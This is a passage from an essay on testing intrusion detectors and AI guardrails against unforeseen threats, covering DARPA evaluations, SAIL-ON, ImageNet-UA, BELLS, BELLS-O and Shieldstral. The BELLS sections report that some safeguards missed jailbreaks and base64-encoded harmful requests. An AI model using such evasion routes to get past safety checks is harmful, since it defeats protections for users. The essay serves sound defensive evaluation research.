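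The detector worked because only 29 outside addresses contacted the base in the simulated training traffic, so an attack from any other address stood out. Mahoney and Chan counted 24,924 addresses in a sample of real traffic from a university server. When they mixed this traffic into the simulation, the detector caught no attacks.

They ran the same comparison on five serious anomaly detectors. The table shows how many of the 177 attacks each one detected, with up to 100 false alarms allowed for most detectors and 200 for SPADE.

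| Detector | Simulated traffic | Mixed with real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| NETAD | 128 | 41 |
| LERAD | 87 | 30 |
| One-byte detector | 79 | 0 |
| PHAD | 51 | 23 |
| ALAD | 47 | 12 |
| SPADE | 6 | 1 |

The scores on simulated traffic were far too high, but the five serious detectors kept the same order. This supports the argument that a test can rank detectors correctly even when it predicts their performance poorly. But the one-byte detector fell from third place to last because it depended entirely on the clue. A ranking can therefore stay correct when a flaw in the test helps every detector about equally, but not when it helps one detector much more than the others.

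These clues made attacks easier to detect, so they don't explain why detection of new attacks was low in 1999. If they affected the 19% figure at all, they probably raised it. They mainly help detectors that look for anything unusual, whereas many of the systems in the 1999 evaluation relied on rules about known attacks.

### Near and far novelty

An ordinary classifier has to choose one of the classes it learned, even if the input fits none of them. Open-set recognition adds the answer "none of these". In a simple version, the classifier gives each known class a score and rejects the input if the highest score is below a threshold. Suppose a guardrail gives a prompt scores of 0.40 for safe, 0.35 for fraud and 0.25 for hate speech. With a threshold of 0.6, it would reject the prompt as unfamiliar and could send it to a person for review. A higher threshold catches more inputs from new classes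 but also rejects more from known ones. The 1998 evaluation included a version of this task, in which participants had to name old attacks but give only a broad category for new ones.

A prompt that open-set recognition labels "none of these" may still be safe. If one in 100 such prompts is harmful, a guardrail that blocks them all will be wrong 99% of the time. Open-set recognition is therefore more useful for choosing which prompts a person should review than for choosing which to block.

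A new class is near if it closely resembles a known one, and far if it doesn't. For a guardrail trained on fraud, a new kind of invoice fraud is near, while a record of two pricing agents colluding is far. The guardrail should do better on the near case, but a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs, like the Deloitte system, should do better on the far one. A developer who reports a score therefore needs to say which type of detector was tested.

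Both types have difficulty detecting a new harm that resembles something safe. HTTP-tunnel, for example, looked like web browsing, so it neither matched a known attack nor stood out as unusual.

### SAIL-ON and novelty on demand

DARPA returned to the subject with its novelty programme, SAIL-ON. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes one of the programme's testing platforms, a Monopoly simulator. One team writes the changes to the game and separate teams build the players. A player must react as soon as a change appears, without stopping to retrain.

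The simulator can generate hundreds of changes and combine them. One change gives the Boardwalk property a colour of its own. Players normally need to own Park Place too before they can build houses on Boardwalk, because the two share a colour, but after this change owning Boardwalk is enough. If both properties changed to the same new colour, the board would look just as different but the best strategy would stay the same, so how new something looks is a poor guide to how much it matters.

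The teams building the players knew what kinds of changes to expect, but not which specific ones they would face. The programme had agreed on categories of novelty, and according to *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, participants added the grades "easy", "medium" and "hard" themselves.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports one player's results, as scored by an evaluator that DARPA funded separately. Each trial had 100 games against three standard opponents. The evaluator introduced a change in one game and kept it for the rest of the trial. Without any change, the player won 76% of its games.

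| Kind of change | Detection score: easy, medium, hard | Games won: easy, medium, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Class, such as a new type of object | 40%, 47%, 48% | 71%, 65%, 29% |
| Attribute, such as a new colour or price | 90%, 90%, 75% | 70%, 94%, 62% |
| Representation, such as a rearranged board | 52%, 32%, 32% | 75%, 78%, 82% |

The difficulty grades predicted the results poorly. The player won more games after a "hard" change to the board than with no change, and it detected "hard" class changes slightly more often than "easy" ones. Evidently, even people who design novelties professionally can't reliably say how difficult they will be, which is a problem for anyone who picks withheld categories by judgement.

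Detecting a change was also a different skill from coping with it. After hard class changes, a competing player won 43% of its games and this one won 29%, although no competitor had a detection score above 24%. Performance in a board game is weak evidence of how well guardrails will detect threats, but an evaluator can generate new changes after the old ones become known, which is a clear advantage over a fixed dataset.

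### Unforeseen attacks on image classifiers

In 2019, researchers usually tested defences for image classifiers on the same attacks they had trained against. The standard attack, L∞, can change every pixel, but only by a small amount. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) assembled a test called ImageNet-UA from six other attacks in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They invented four of these attacks, including artificial fog and snow arranged to cause as many errors as possible.

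They scored each defence against each attack at six strengths:

score = 100 × (sum of the defence's accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies from training on that attack)

A score of 100 means the defence does as well as models trained on the attack. This separates attacks that are hard for all systems from those that are hard only for systems that haven't seen them. A held-out category score for a guardrail could use the same correction, dividing recall on the withheld category by recall on that category after full training. For LEG, that would give 58% for copyright (14 prompts caught when the category was withheld, 24 after full training) and 98% for fraud.

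The table compares models trained on L∞ attacks of increasing strength with an undefended model and one trained on L2 attacks, which limit the overall size of the changes rather than the change to each pixel.

| Training | Score against L∞ | Average score on the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, strength 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, strength 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, strength 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
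| L2, strength 2,400 | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Stronger L∞ training improved scores on both familiar and unforeseen attacks up to a point, after which the familiar score kept rising while the unforeseen score fell. The model with the highest L∞ score did 13 points worse on unforeseen attacks than the L2 model. This is good evidence for the defenders' claim that testing on familiar threats can lead developers to choose the wrong system, though it doesn't show that six invented attacks represent future ones.

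Kang and colleagues published the code for all six attacks and advised developers not to train on them. The attacks were therefore unforeseen only for developers who followed that advice.

### From BELLS to BELLS-O

In *BELLS*, Dorn, Variengien and colleagues (2024) proposed similar tests for AI safeguards, called "emerging failure tests". These would be small datasets of recently discovered problems, gathered from research papers, online forums and vulnerability reports. They would be a proxy for performance on failures that a safeguard's developers did not know about. Independent third parties could keep some of the tests private and run them. As a problem became well known, its test would move to a separate group of "established" tests and new ones would replace it.

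This schedule addresses a weakness of the DARPA data, whose new attacks were no longer new once the data was published. However, Dorn and colleagues left the emerging failure tests to future work and built only a dataset of AI agents behaving well or badly in text adventure games. Their proposed sources also contain only problems that somebody has already reported, so a developer who reads the same papers and forums would know about them too.

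A later version of BELLS, described in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025), did test safeguards on the market, using three families of jailbreak and 11 categories of harm. Specialised safeguards recognised some known jailbreak patterns, but sometimes missed almost all harmful questions that were asked directly or encoded in base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters. The study concluded that detecting varied misuse requires the general abilities of large language models.

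A year later, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers on 11 categories of harm and 13 jailbreak techniques, and its results differed from those of the earlier study. On direct requests, the best specialised guardrails matched the best general-purpose models, with detection rates of 93% to 96%. General-purpose models had the higher median detection rate on three of four jailbreak datasets, while two specialised detectors were best at spotting prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads). Both the guardrails and the test prompts had changed between the two studies, so it is unclear whether the old ranking was wrong or out of date.

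BELLS-O fixes several problems with developers' own tests. None of its authors sells guardrails. A language model paraphrased the synthetic prompts in the direct-request dataset to remove signs of which model had written them. This should make it harder for a guardrail to recognise the source instead of the harm. The benchmark also reports false positives.

However, it doesn't really test novelty, because it uses established harms and documented jailbreak techniques, and can't exclude techniques that each vendor has already trained against. About 40% of the harmful prompts in most categories of direct requests came from existing safety datasets, which the guardrails may have been trained on. The data isn't secret either, since researchers can request access to it. Waibl and colleagues also left out attacks optimised against a particular model, since these depend on the model used to find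 them. Piet and colleagues' detector did worst on automated attacks of that general kind.

### Shieldstral's separate taxonomy

Some developers build a separate test themselves to try to get part of the benefit of an outside one. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter guardrail that answers a yes-or-no question about a piece of content, such as whether it promotes violence. The training data included synthetic examples based on a taxonomy of 73 narrow categories. For the test, they designed a taxonomy of 52 narrow categories from scratch and used different language models to write and check the examples.

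Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3 on this test, while OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard reached 94.1. Calvi and colleagues reasonably argue that memorised training labels can't explain Shieldstral's score, because the two taxonomies use different names and boundaries. But the harms themselves were not new, since the paper's own comparison matches each of the 12 broad test categories to something in the training taxonomy. For example, "Indiscriminate weapons" became "WMDs", and one broad training category for crime became three in the test.

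The test also gives the guardrail a question that describes the harm. Many of the wrong answers come from content that is unsafe in a different way, so a model might have to recognise that a text about kidnapping is not about physical assault. Like DynaBench, the test measures how well a guardrail follows a new policy, not how it handles a harm that nobody has described.

The model did worse at an earlier stage of training. Using only public datasets, it had an F1 of 61.1 on a validation set built from the new taxonomy, with 90.8% precision but only 46.0% recall. Adding synthetic training examples raised F1 to 84.4 and recall to 95.0%. The same language models wrote both the synthetic examples and the validation set, so some of this gain may have come from a shared writing style. But the final model scored 88.7 on the validation set and 91.3 on the test set, which came from different models.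 If the two sets are about equally difficult, style probably had little effect on the final score.

### Who invents the threats, and whether they stay secret

| Test | Who supplies the new threats | Secret before the test? | Still new after publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, 1998 and 1999 | An outside laboratory | Yes | No |
| SAIL-ON | A separate evaluation team | Individual changes, but not the kinds | Yes, if the team generates more |
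| ImageNet-UA | The researchers who built the test | No | Only for developers who don't train on them |
| BELLS emerging failure tests (proposed) | Third parties who collect recent failures | Partly | No, but others replace them |
| BELLS-O | Independent researchers, using known threats | No, but access is restricted | Mostly not new to begin with |
| Shieldstral | The guardrail's own developers | Not from the developers | New wording, familiar harms |

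Of the completed tests, the DARPA evaluations come closest to real surprise, because the threats were both hidden and partly invented. Their main weakness is that invented threats are not a sample of future ones. An evaluator who wants to expose weaknesses will tend to invent difficult attacks. Most of the real zero-day attacks that Jibunoh and colleagues reviewed combined a new flaw with familiar behaviour, so an attack as unusual as HTTP-tunnel may be harder than a typical new threat. Scores on invented threats could therefore underestimate performance on future threats, while scores on withheld categories could overestimate it.

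A secret test also becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if nobody leaks the data. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of a guardrail to a private test, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the highest score will be about 9 points above that version's true performance. An evaluator can reduce this inflation by limiting the number of submissions or replacing the threats after each round.

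Publishing the test data has a larger effect. The top four systems in the blind 1999 test caught between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were meant to detect. NETAD, which Mahoney and Chan developed after the data came out, caught 128 of 177 attacks (72%) in the simulated traffic. Better methods may account for part of the improvement, but accidental clues in the traffic clearly helped. Later researchers could also study the attacks while designing their systems.

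### Testing the proxy directly

None of these tests shows whether a held-out category score predicts performance on new threats, because none of them compares the two for the same detectors. A direct study would have to do the following.

1. Freeze several detectors on a fixed date, along with their alarm thresholds and any written policies, and set them all to the same false positive rate.
2. Withhold each known category in turn, retrain each detector, and publish all the scores.
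3. Agree on a rule for what will count as a new category, such as a harm that appears in at least two public taxonomies after the date and in none before it.
4. Have an independent group collect examples of each new category from sources that don't depend on the frozen detectors. Otherwise the examples will be mostly those that the detectors caught.
5. Run the frozen detectors on these examples and compare the results with the published scores.

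As in the proposed malware test, each detector's forecast error is its leave-one-category-out average minus its average recall on the new categories.

Some of this error could come from differences in users or writing styles rather than from new categories, so the group should also collect fresh examples of the old categories. Suppose a guardrail scored 80% on held-out categories but catches 60% of prompts from new categories, an error of 20 points. If its recall on old categories has also fallen from 95% to 80%, a change in the source of the prompts could explain about 15 of the 20 points.

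The study would need a lot of new categories. LEG's recall on its four withheld categories had a standard deviation of about 25 points. If new categories vary as much, estimating average recall to within 10 points would take about

(1.96 × 25 / 10)² ≈ 24 categories

That is about twice the number of named harms in WildGuardMix, so a study of harmful subjects could take years. New jailbreak techniques appear faster than new harmful subjects. Dabas and colleagues drew on 32 attack papers from two years, so a study that withheld techniques might finish much sooner.

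Checking the ranking would probably take fewer categories, because every detector faces the same ones and an unusually hard category lowers all their scores. Kendall's tau is one way to measure how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of detectors that stay in the same order minus the number that switch, divided by the total number of pairs. Five detectors make ten pairs, so if eight keep their order and two switch, tau is 0.6. Even if the held-out scores had no relation to the later ranking, five detectors would have a 1-in-120 chance of finishing in the predicted order.

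The study should also check whether simpler scores predict just as well. If scores from a random split rank the detectors just as accurately, withholding categories doesn't help choose between them.

Existing work covers only parts of this design. The time-ordered studies of malware and jailbreaks tested detectors on later threats, but did not first record how the same detectors performed on withheld categories. The DARPA evaluations added hidden new attacks, but also omitted that step.

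A researcher could run a rough version of this test now on the 1998 DARPA data, which include labelled old attacks and 15 types that were new at the time. They would train several standard detectors on the old attacks, withholding each type in turn, and check whether scores on the withheld types predict recall on the 15 new ones. Mixing in real traffic, as Mahoney and Chan did, would remove many of the accidental clues. The result would apply to network attacks from the 1990s, and the margin of error would be wide with only 15 new types, but the test would compare the proxy with the quantity it is meant to predict.
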